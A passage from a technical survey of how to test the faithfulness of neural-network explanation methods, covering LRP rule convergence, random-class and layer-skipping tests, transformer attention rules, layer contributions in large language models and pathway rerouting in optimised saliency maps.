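| LRP-z | Keeps them unchanged | No convergence |

The problem occurs even in the six-layer network, where the median cosine for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999. The threshold of 0.99 is less strict than it looks, since unit vectors with that cosine are still 0.14 apart, compared with 0.0014 at a cosine of 0.999999.

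The most convincing evidence about the cause comes from a version of DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues changed only by stopping positive and negative relevance from influencing each other. This splits the backward pass into two chains of matrices. The matrices in the positive chain are non-negative, and so is the product of any two matrices in the negative chain. By the theorem, both chains should converge, and they did. Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear and the theorem doesn't apply.

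When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16 from the last layer down, the methods fell into the same two groups. They also found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation's failure at the deepest layers doesn't depend on that bug.

### Explaining a random class

A companion test uses the finished maps to check whether information from deeper layers survives the backward pass. For the same image, the tester makes one map for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class, then compares them. The network stays as trained, which avoids the objection that nobody uses a network with random layers. The test takes one extra backward pass per image.

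Sixt and colleagues found an SSIM very close to 1 between the two maps for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Two classes can share evidence, so a value of 0.8 isn't a fault in itself. Fur, for example, is evidence for both "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and a faithful map should highlight it for both. A photograph that contains both animals gives a clearer test, because the two maps should highlight different places. Most benchmark photographs show a single object, which Sixt and colleagues give as one reason people had overlooked the problem.

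The test shares some weaknesses with weight randomisation. A method that outputs new random noise for each map would pass it. Passing also shows only that some information from the last layer reaches the map, since the choice of logit changes only what that layer contributes.

A failure matters less for some uses. Sixt and colleagues concede that the maps of evidence for Alzheimer's disease may still be useful, because small local features predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. Such a map can show where the relevant tissue is, but not whether the network counted it for or against the diagnosis. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, gives an example of this limit. Applied to a class with a negative logit, the z⁺-rule gave negative scores to all the features, including those that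 supported the class.

### Different rules at different layers

The developers of LRP knew that some of its maps hardly changed with the class, and they mainly addressed this by combining rules. A common recipe uses the ε-rule in the dense layers, the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers and a "flat" rule, which spreads relevance evenly over a unit's inputs, in the first layer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) calls this an established best practice and justifies it by the noise of gradients in deep networks. Positive rules do give cleaner maps. When Sixt and colleagues raised α to 5, convergence on VGG-16 weakened, but the maps became noisier.

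On VGG-16, the combination partly helps. Relevance keeps its signs through the dense layers, so it still differs between classes when it reaches the convolutional layers, where the convergence starts. The deeper layers can therefore determine how much relevance each region of the image gets, but not which details stand out within a region. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) compares this to a fixed map that the dense layers rescale in a coarse grid, for example 8 by 8. The map looks sharp, but its class-specific part is about as coarse as a Grad-CAM map.

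ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, and its average pooling passes the same gradient back to every position. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 kernels can mix relevance from most of the image. Sixt and colleagues found that combining rules did not prevent the convergence across the whole image in ResNet-50.

The γ-rule is a compromise between the signed and the positive rules. It multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before computing the shares. If a unit receives contributions of 3 and −2, the shares are 3 and −2 with γ = 0, 2.14 and −1.14 with γ = 0.25, and 1.5 and −0.5 with γ = 1. As γ grows, they approach the 1 and 0 of the z⁺-rule. Convergence therefore probably depends on γ, which can be set anywhere from 0 upward. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tried five values between 0 and 0.25,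 while Binder and colleagues decreased γ from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested the αβ-rule but not the γ-rule, so anyone who uses the γ-rule should measure CSC at the chosen setting.

The evidence that combinations of rules are more faithful is mixed. Sarpong and Commey write that combinations are empirically more faithful than any single rule. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, one LRP configuration outperformed all the other attribution methods. However, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) found that the ε-rule in the deeper blocks with the z⁺-rule below performed about as well as the ε-rule alone. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes the z⁺-rule as the least noisy,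 but reports higher faithfulness for the γ-rule on one object detector.

Sarpong and Commey also assign the γ-rule to the upper layers of a classifier. The combinations above reverse this order and keep the signed rules near the output. The order matters because a strongly positive rule in the dense layers would remove the difference between classes before relevance reached the convolutional layers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) advises users to justify the rule they choose for each layer, and they could do so with a CSC plot.

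### Contrastive variants

Another remedy is to subtract what the classes have in common. Contrastive LRP makes one map for the chosen class and a second for all other classes combined, scales each map to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) instead builds the contrast into the starting relevance, using the gradient of the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities.

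In the worked example, the chain has converged after four layers, and the scaled maps for "cat" and "dog" are almost identical, at (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.008, −0.008). Setting the negative value to zero leaves (0.008, 0), and rescaling for display turns this into (1, 0), which looks like decisive evidence for the first feature. The small difference does come from the deeper layers, so the contrast still has some meaning here, but after 14 layers it would be mostly rounding error.

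Contrastive LRP therefore hides the convergence without removing it. CSC would still detect the convergence because the backward rules are unchanged, but the random-class test would not, because the subtraction makes the maps differ by design. Subtraction can also remove too much. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) reports that both contrastive versions of LRP often delete important parts of the target object, and sometimes all of it.

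Contrastive Excitation BP, a related method, changes the rule in the last dense layer so that its matrix contains negative entries. In a network with one dense layer, this makes the map depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues point out that adding more dense layers that use the positive rule would make the map insensitive to the class again.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* compares maps across classes and keeps only the pixels where the chosen class scores highest. This would not help a fully converged z⁺-rule. The maps would all be the same pattern multiplied by different logits, so the class with the highest logit would score highest at every pixel. In the four-layer example, "cat" scores highest on both features, so its map doesn't change.

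### What Deep Taylor Decomposition justifies

Supporters of LRP have often cited a theory, Deep Taylor Decomposition, as a reason to trust its rules. The theory explains a function by comparing the input x with a nearby root point x̃, usually one at which the output is zero:

f(x) = f(x̃) + ∇f(x̃)·(x − x̃)

A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network at x around a root point x̃ is exact if both points lie in the same linear piece of the function. Each feature's score is its part of the first-order term. Deep Taylor Decomposition applies this expansion layer by layer, from the output to the input, and each choice of root point gives a different backward rule.

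The function ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4) at (1, 6), with an output of 4, shows how much freedom this leaves. The root points lie on the line where 2·x1 + x2 = 4, at which the ReLU switches off:

| Root point | Scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 3), the point in the direction of the origin | 1 and 3, as with the z⁺-rule |
| (−0.6, 5.2), the nearest point | 3.2 and 0.8 |
| (−1, 6) | 4 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 and 4 |

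The scores always add up to 4, but a suitable choice of root point can justify any division of the 4. The theory gives reasons to prefer some root points over others, based on the range of values a layer can receive, but these reasons still do not determine a single rule.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that the same freedom exists in deep networks. If the root points stay constant while the input moves within one linear piece, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by x − x̃, which is nearly gradient times input. If the root points may vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. They also checked the root points behind four common rules on a small, random three-layer network. Every rule placed some root points outside the linear piece containing the input, where the formula is no longer exact.

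The theory therefore does not rule out the convergence. The z⁺-rule satisfies the theory, but so would a rule with the opposite behaviour. This is a reason to test each rule by measurement, though it does not show that every rule derived from the theory gives wrong maps.

Sixt and Landgraf also resolved an apparent counterexample. An earlier study had found that the z⁺-rule highlighted the relevant objects particularly well in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. It suggested that the convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to an accuracy of 93.47% and compared 1,000 maps. Explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", did not visibly change the map. Asking a different question about the same picture moved the highlights to other objects.

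This happens because the question enters the network in the middle, where the network attaches it to every pair of positions in the image. The question therefore changes the activations that the z⁺-rule uses to compute its shares. A converged map can thus contain information about which parts of the image the network responded to, and can locate the right object, without depending on how the deeper layers turned that information into an answer. A localisation test can't detect this failure because it uses only the map for the correct answer.

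### Rules for transformers

Transformers, which underlie most language models, add an operation that the original LRP rules did not cover. In an attention layer, each token gets an output that is a weighted average of vectors computed from the other tokens:

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d), O = A·V

Q and K, whose vectors have length d, determine how much weight each token gives to the others. The matrix A holds these attention weights, and V holds the vectors to be averaged. Both A and V depend on the input, so a backward rule has to divide relevance between them.

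*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its rule, called CP-LRP, treats A as constant and sends all the relevance through V, so the map cannot show why the network attended to one token rather than another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) sends half the relevance through A and half through V, and adds a rule for the softmax. In the paper's tests on several language models and a vision transformer, this method was more faithful than the alternatives.

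*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), which is 24, multiplying x1 by x2 first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying x2 by x3 first gives 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and removing any one input lowers the output by 24. Splitting the 24 evenly among the three inputs would give each 8. The two orders of multiplication also gave different explanation maps in small attention networks trained on handwritten digits.

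You et al. then compared both rules with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to one token at a time. On BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many tokens. Treating A as constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the earlier ones. So the choice of backward rule matters in the deeper layers of transformers too, though agreement with leave-one-out differs from convergence.

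Other studies have changed different parts of the procedure. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early programs applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the layers between them. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, add relevance for the position of each token, which earlier rules left out. Their last step adds up only the positive scores, which discards the evidence against the output. It does not cause the chain to converge, because it happens only once, at the input. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compared two attention rules for the language model Mistral and chose the one that gave more faithful explanations. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*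 (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules for more than heatmaps, applying them to reduce false statements while a model generates its answer.

AttnLRP may converge less than the z⁺-rule. It uses the signed ε-rule in the linear layers of language models, so the theorem does not apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes this kind of LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which makes it similar to LRP-z, one of the two methods that did not converge. However, the αβ-rule with α = 2 converged even though it also has negative entries. The case is less clear for vision transformers, where Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule to reduce noise.

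Skip connections would slow any convergence but might not prevent it. If half the relevance in the two-unit example bypassed each layer, the difference between the columns would shrink to 0.65 of its size per layer instead of 0.3. After 24 layers, it would still fall to about 0.00003 of its original size.

Attention rollout is the transformer method most likely to converge, because it multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, and these matrices have no negative entries. Achtibat and colleagues point out that rollout's maps are not specific to any output, so it would fail the random-class test even if it did not converge.

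Nobody appears to have measured CSC for any of these transformer methods. Sixt and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and the newer studies mostly evaluate their rules by removing tokens or image patches, or by comparing maps with marked objects. The measurement would need little adaptation. The tester would propagate two random relevance vectors back from the last block and compute their cosine similarity in every earlier block, both at each token and over all tokens together. For the random-class test on a language model, the tester could choose from thousands of alternative next words. If there are only two answers, such as "positive" and "negative", the signed maps may correctly be near opposites, so the tester should not take absolute values before comparing them.

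## Measuring what each layer really contributes

Randomising weights, comparing the maps for two classes and measuring CSC can all show that the deeper layers affect an explanation, but not whether the effect is the right size. If the last ten layers of a network barely change its output, a faithful explanation should barely depend on them. If they account for most of the output, a slight dependence is too little. To judge this, a tester has to measure each layer's contribution to the output independently of the explanation method under test.

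### Three ways to measure a contribution

In a network with skip connections, each layer adds an update Δ_l to a running state:

h_(l+1) = h_l + Δ_l

The simplest measurement is to skip a layer. The tester sets the layer's update to zero, runs the later layers on the altered state, and records how much the output changes. The earlier layers' results stay the same and can be reused, so skipping each layer of a 32-layer network in turn takes about 16 forward passes in total. In a plain chain such as VGG-16, skipping a whole layer this way would leave the next layer with no input, so the tester has to overwrite some of the layer's activations with zeros or average values instead.

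The tester can also replace a layer's update with the one the same layer computes for another input. This measures how much the layer contributes to the difference between the network's outputs for two inputs, such as photographs of a cat and a dog. If the layer adds the same update for both, the replacement has no effect, even if skipping the layer would ruin the output. Replacing the whole state instead would be uninformative, because the network would then produce the other input's output whichever layer the tester chose.

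The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the state after each earlier layer. A single forward pass then gives a prediction at every depth. But the earlier layers did not learn to produce states in the form that the output step requires, so a poor early prediction does not prove that the information is missing.

Skipping a layer has a similar weakness, since it can give the later layers a state unlike any in training. Suppose a layer adds about 10 to one number in the state for every input, and the later layers depend on it. Removing that constant may badly damage the output, even though the constant carries no information about the input. Replacing the layer's update with its average over many inputs keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies. A result is more convincing if it holds whether the update is replaced with zeros, its average or its values from another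 input.

### Why the contributions may not add up

Three hypothetical networks each have three layers and an input of 1. In all of them the running total goes from 1 to 2, then 3, then 6, so the layers add 1, 1 and 3. The networks differ only in how their layers compute these updates.

| Network | How the layers compute their updates | Fall in output after skipping layer 1, 2 or 3 | Sum of the falls |
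|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1, 1 and 3 times the original input | 1, 1, 3 | 5 |
| Multiplying | 1, 0.5 and 1 times the running total | 3, 2, 3 | 8 |
| Topping-up | The first two add the original input, and the third raises the total to 6 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |

The layers together raise the total by 5. In the additive network, the falls in output from skipping each layer in turn sum to exactly 5. In the multiplying network, skipping the first layer makes the total go from 1 to 1.5 and then 3. The output falls by 3, although the layer added only 1, because the later layers multiply its update. In the topping-up network, skipping either or both of the first two layers doesn't change the output, because the third layer compensates. Yet those two layers contribute 2 of the 5 when no layer is skipped.

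An explanation based only on the activations would be the same for each of these networks, because their activations are identical. A tester should therefore report the sum of the falls next to the total change from skipping all the layers. A large gap between the two means that the layers interact and that no single list of contributions is correct.

Shapley values always add up to the total. They are 1, 1 and 3 for the additive network, about 1.92, 1.17 and 1.92 for the multiplying one, and 0.5, 0.5 and 4 for the topping-up one. But they average over networks with several layers missing, which are even further from normal operation. A 32-layer network also has 4.3 billion possible combinations of layers, so *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) estimates the contributions with a surrogate. Choosing which layers to remove based on these estimates worked as well as or better than other selection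 methods.

### What the deeper layers of language models contribute

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Besides the change in output, they measured how far skipping layer s changes the update of a later layer l:

influence of s on l = ‖Δ_l − Δ̄_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

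where Δ̄_l is the later layer's update after the skip. In the small networks, skipping the first layer has an influence on the third of 0 in the additive network, 0.5 in the multiplying one (its update falls from 3 to 1.5) and 0.33 in the topping-up one (it rises from 3 to 4).

Layers in the second half of Llama had much less influence on later layers than those in the first half did. One reason is that the running state grows with depth, so each later update is a smaller share of it. Yet skipping second-half layers changed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping earlier ones. The second half therefore resembles the additive network, in that its layers affect the prediction but depend little on each other.

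However, most layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on future tokens. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping a layer only up to a random position in the text and measuring the effect on the tokens after that position. An explanation of the next token should therefore depend substantially on the deeper layers, while an explanation of how an early word affected a much later one may correctly depend on them very little. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same procedure to protein language models.

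To test whether harder problems use more layers, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l:

d = Σ_l l·e_l / Σ_l e_l

If we measure effects by the drop in output, the score is 2.4 for the additive network, 2.0 for the multiplying one and 3.0 for the topping-up one. In Llama, the score did not rise with harder mathematics problems or with more reasoning steps in a question.

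Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended this to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They define effective depth as the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction, and locate it in three ways. The first method finds where the updates, on average, begin to point in the same direction as the running state. The other two use the logit lens to compare early predictions with the final one. One finds where the distance between the two drops below half its maximum, and the other finds where the overlap of their top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results on GSM8K as a share of all layers.

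| Model | Layers | Direction of updates | Distance from final prediction | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models underuse their depth, and that model size, training for long reasoning and harder tasks make little difference. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that by the logit lens most of these models settle on a prediction only in the last tenth or so of their layers. The value of 0.07 is probably a measurement error, since the same model scored 0.75 and 0.89 on two other tasks, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. Any report of a model's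 effective depth should name the measure used.

A layer's measured contribution depends just as much on the task and the scoring method. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same multiple-choice benchmark in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the given answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deeper layers also caused large drops. On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer) of Qwen3-8B could lower accuracy by more than 0.5. Removing a single attention head in layer 35 sometimes lowered it by about 0.6.

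Testing a layer on long written answers can exaggerate its importance, because small errors accumulate. If removing a layer gives each token a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance of being error-free. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, avoided this by asking Llama-3.1-8B 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially, so these layers contribute to the arithmetic itself.

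The sensitive layers also differed between models and tasks. Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B caused many unbalanced parentheses in program code. Removing layer 24 of Mistral-7B made the model add rambling text after a valid answer, which hardly affected its scores. Summaries of news articles stayed largely intact after most removals. A tester should therefore measure the layers' contributions on the model, inputs and output that the explanation covers, instead of taking them from a published study.

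Retraining a model after removing layers tests whether the remaining layers can learn to do without them. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the models on GSM8K. Llama's accuracy recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model. This recovery does not mean that the removed layers contributed less to the original model's answers.

### Scoring an explanation against the measured contributions

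With a contribution for each layer, a tester can score any explanation that also gives each layer a score. Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, did this for a network with a structural explanation. LAYA replaces the usual output layer with one that combines the activations of all L hidden layers:

h = Σ_i α_i(x)·g_i(h_i)

Here g_i converts the activations of layer i to a common size, and the weights α_i, which depend on the input and sum to 1, serve as the explanation. The leave-one-layer-out test has four steps:

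1. Record the network's confidence p in its predicted class.
2. Mask the activations of layer i in the sum above and record the new confidence. The contribution of layer i is the fall, p − p^(−i). Repeat this for every layer.
3. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the explanation's layer scores and these contributions.
4. Record the fall in confidence for the layer that the explanation ranks highest.

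Vessio compared LAYA's weights with four alternatives: random scores, one fixed set of weights for every image, and integrated gradients and gradient times activation, both computed for the hidden layers. Each cell gives the average rank correlation, then the average fall in confidence.

| Layer scores | Fashion-MNIST, 3 layers | CIFAR-10, 3 layers | Artworks, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00; 0.25 | 0.01; 0.23 | −0.01; 0.06 |
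| Fixed weights | 0.26; 0.55 | 0.90; 0.67 | 0.34; 0.34 |
| LAYA's weights | 0.86; 0.69 | 0.83; 0.67 | 0.36; 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89; 0.69 | 0.91; 0.67 | 0.43; 0.47 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.90; 0.70 | 0.90; 0.67 | 0.42; 0.57 |

The fixed weights are a useful control because they contain no information about the individual image. On CIFAR-10 they still had a higher rank correlation than LAYA's own weights. The last layer dominates for nearly every image in that network, so an explanation that always ranks it first can score well. With three layers and no ties, the rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. An average of 0.90 would result if about 80% of the images had all three layers in the right order and the rest had two layers of neighbouring rank swapped.

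Gradient methods have an advantage in this test. In the multiplying network, the later layers multiply anything the first layer adds by 1.5 and then by 2, so the gradient for the first layer's update is 3. Gradient times update gives 3, 2 and 3 for the three layers, which exactly matches the falls from skipping them. It also matches the falls in the other two networks, because all three functions are linear between the normal and altered states. LAYA's output step is shallow, so gradient times activation comes close to predicting the effect of masking. Gradient methods therefore score highly partly because they are similar to the test.

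LAYA's weights lack this advantage because they don't account for the size of the activations they multiply. If a layer has a weight of 0.6 and its activations would add 1 to the class score before weighting, it contributes 0.6. A layer with a weight of 0.4 whose activations would add 5 contributes 2. A built-in explanation can therefore rank the layers wrongly even though it is part of the computation.

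The test also measures only a layer's direct effect on the output. Masking layer 1 in the sum does not remove its effect on layers 2 and 3. For an ordinary network, skipping the layer and rerunning the rest would measure both its direct and indirect effects.

An explanation map of the input has no layer scores to correlate, but a tester can skip each layer in turn, recompute the map, and check whether the skips that change the output most also change the map most. Noisy gradients can distort this check too, so it needs the same control as the weight randomisation test.

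### Comparing methods at the same layer

Many comparisons of explanation methods are unfair because the methods explain different parts of the network. Grad-CAM usually has to explain only the few steps after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients go all the way back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this difference by splitting the network in two:

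f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

They treated the output of f_pre as the input to be explained, so any method can start at any layer. They tested the methods on VGG11 and ResNet-18 with grids of four photographs, each of a different class, and measured the share of the positive scores for a class that fell on the photograph of that class. A uniform map scores 0.25.

At the pixels, gradient methods did little better than that. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM, which did very poorly at early layers. Grad-CAM had therefore seemed better than these two methods mostly because of the layer where practitioners apply it. Some differences remained, as RISE did poorly at all layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* repeated the comparison on deeper networks,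 including VGG19 and ResNet-152, and found the same trends.

A stricter test by Rao and colleagues showed a remaining weakness of Grad-CAM. They changed the network so that each photograph in the grid had its own classifier and could not influence the other classifiers, and they put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. When a method explains the classifier for one of these photographs, any score it gives the other must be wrong. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages the gradients over the whole grid, while the gradient methods gave the other photograph no score.

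Blurring a pixel-level map also closed much of the gap. On VGG11, strongly blurred integrated gradients located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explained the whole network. On ResNet-18, blurring did not help gradient times input. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which shifts activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. They got a similar result after adding batch normalisation to VGG11.

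Because of this split, a depth-sensitivity result applies to a method at a particular layer. Grad-CAM may depend strongly on the deeper layers simply because it starts close to the output. To find out whether it handles depth better than another method, the tester has to start both at the same layer.

### Choosing the layer

Several recent studies question the usual advice to apply Grad-CAM and related methods to the layer closest to the classifier, which is chosen because its activations correspond most closely to whole objects.

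Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the maps for a network's two most likely classes on the same image. They counted a method as class-sensitive if the top 5% of pixels in the two maps typically overlapped by less than half. This threshold is lenient, since unrelated maps would overlap by about 5%. On DenseNet-201, all six methods passed at the last convolution. At a normalisation layer even closer to the classifier, only ScoreCAM and the paper's own method passed. The paper's method removes what the class shares with similar classes.

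Williamson and colleagues think the last convolution works better because few of its channels are active, on average fewer than 20 per class compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. But the convolution has only 32 channels and the normalisation layer has 1,920, so the shares of active channels may be similar. More importantly, the classifier uses all 1,920 channels, while a map of the last convolution shows the contribution of only 32. Such a map can differ clearly between classes and still omit most of the evidence. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of layer can reverse a test result, but not that the last convolution gives a more faithful map.

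In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) tested explanation methods at different layers of VGG16. Selectivity measures how the network's output falls as the top-ranked parts of the image are removed. Lower scores are better for both selectivity and max-sensitivity. The pointing score is higher if the explanation map's peak lies on the object.

| Method and layer | Selectivity | Pointing | Max-sensitivity |
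|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, layer 2 | 3.128 | 0.855 | 5.508 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 2.792 | 0.798 | 2.656 |
| Grad-CAM++, layer 30 | 5.955 | 0.827 | 0.401 |
| LRP (γ = 0.25), input | 3.189 | 0.680 | 0.519 |
| LRP (γ = 0.25), layer 14 | 3.593 | 0.611 | 0.491 |
| Random scores | 3.570 | 0.458 | – |

Selectivity favours the finer maps of earlier layers whatever they show, because removing scattered pixels damages an image more than removing one compact region. Layer 14 had far better selectivity than layer 30, but random scores also had much better selectivity than Grad-CAM++. The finer maps were much less stable. LayerCAM's max-sensitivity at layer 2 was nearly 14 times that of Grad-CAM++ at layer 30. The best layer therefore depends on which property the user needs. Because the rows use different methods, they do not isolate the effect of the layer.

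Some methods combine several layers instead of choosing one. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) enlarge the maps of a shallow layer and selected deeper layers to image size and multiply them, so only pixels with high scores in every map stay bright. They evaluate the result with a score that combines faithfulness, consistency and compactness. For Grad-CAM++, multiplication raised this score from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer Swin-Tiny. For Guided Grad-CAM, it lowered the score on all four networks they tested.

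The gains need to be read with caution because multiplying maps automatically makes the result more compact. A pixel that scores 0.5 in four maps ends up with 0.06. The baseline was also the shallow layer alone, so the table does not show whether the combined map is better than the deepest map by itself. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that their method cannot recover a region that one of the maps left out.

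For vision transformers, *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) applies an explanation method once from each starting layer and adds the resulting maps instead of multiplying them. The sum can include every starting layer or only those from the middle on. Starting from the middle usually worked better, because maps that began at the earliest layers were noisy. Adding the maps gives deeper layers more weight by design. In a 12-layer network, a sum that starts from the middle contains six maps, and the method passes through the last layer in all six but through the seventh layer in only one. Measuring the layers' contributions would show whether that weighting suits the network, but Mehri and colleagues instead judged the maps by removing and adding patches and by comparing them with marked objects.

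### Maps that reroute the computation

Tests that add or remove pixels measure only the network's output. A map can score well on them even if the selected pixels produce the right output through different units from those that produced the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

They demonstrated it with a method that directly maximises the insertion score. To compute this score, a program starts from a blank image, adds the pixels in the order of the map, and averages the network's confidence in the class over the steps. The optimised maps had by far the highest insertion scores but looked like scattered fragments. To find out which units produced the output, Zhang and McMillan used a form of ablation:

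1. Run the network on the original image and zero the channel in the last feature block whose removal lowers the confidence most. Repeat this until the confidence has fallen below half its original value.
2. Compute the insertion score of the map, A, with the network intact.
3. Compute it again with the selected channels set to zero throughout. Call this A_−S.
4. Divide the second score by the first: ρ = A_−S / A.

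If the map leads the network to use the same channels as the original image did, zeroing those channels should lower the insertion score a lot and give a low ρ. A ρ near 1 means the score hardly depends on those channels. Zeroing the same number of random channels gave a ρ of about 0.995, so the number of zeroed channels does not explain a low ρ.

Zhang and McMillan also ran the optimisation on completely black images, so any evidence for the class had to come from the pattern of the mask. The table gives the results for VGG16 on ImageNet, including variants with a filter called ClipGrad. Its strict form blocks every optimisation step that would move an activation further from its value on the original image.

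| Map | Insertion score | ρ | Black images recognised as the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | – |
| Optimised, no filter | 0.729 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| Optimised, strict filter | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| Optimised, filter for inactive units only | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| Optimised, one-sided filter | 0.557 | 0.424 | 95.2% |

Without a filter, the method almost always made the network predict the requested class for a black image. Much of its high insertion score is therefore weak evidence about the original prediction. A single check is not enough, because the one-sided filter has a ρ close to that of ordinary methods but fails on black images.

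Ordinary methods had a ρ between 0.36 and 0.46 on VGG16 and ResNet-50. Rerouting is therefore mainly a danger for methods that optimise a map against the same score later used to evaluate it. The test worked less well on a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan hid image patches instead of channels. The unfiltered method had a ρ of 0.453 there, slightly below AttnLRP's 0.467, although AttnLRP does not optimise the insertion score.

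Like other ablations, ρ depends on what replaces the missing activations. Zeros can create unnatural states, while average values sometimes raised the insertion score above its intact level, apparently because they introduced patterns that the network detected as features. ρ also has no threshold above which a map is wrong. Removing most of an image's pixels always changes the hidden activations to some extent, so ρ is better for comparing maps than for certifying that a single map is correct.

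The channels all come from one block near the output, so ρ does not show whether the rest of the computation stayed the same. In a network with skip connections, a tester could extend the check by skipping each layer in turn and measuring how much the output falls, once for the original image and once for a version that keeps only the map's top pixels. If ranking the layers by these falls gives a similar order for both versions, the network probably uses its depth in the same way for both. If a layer matters greatly for one version and hardly at all for the other, the top pixels may lead to the same answer through a shortcut.

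## Testing explanations made of the network's own parts

Two explanation maps of the same image score the same pixels, so a tester can compare them directly. Structural explanations instead consist of concepts, rules or internal connections. Each kind needs its own definition of when an explanation has changed and its own way of counting computing cost.

### Networks that add up weighted concepts

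Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed the self-explaining network, a linear model whose coefficients depend on the input:

f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x)·h_i(x)

Here h_i(x) measures how strongly concept i is present, and θ_i(x) is its coefficient. One deep network computes the concept values and another computes the coefficients. The explanation lists each concept's value and coefficient. If the concept "diagonal stroke" has a value of 0.9 and a coefficient of 2 for the digit 7, it adds 1.8 to the score for 7.

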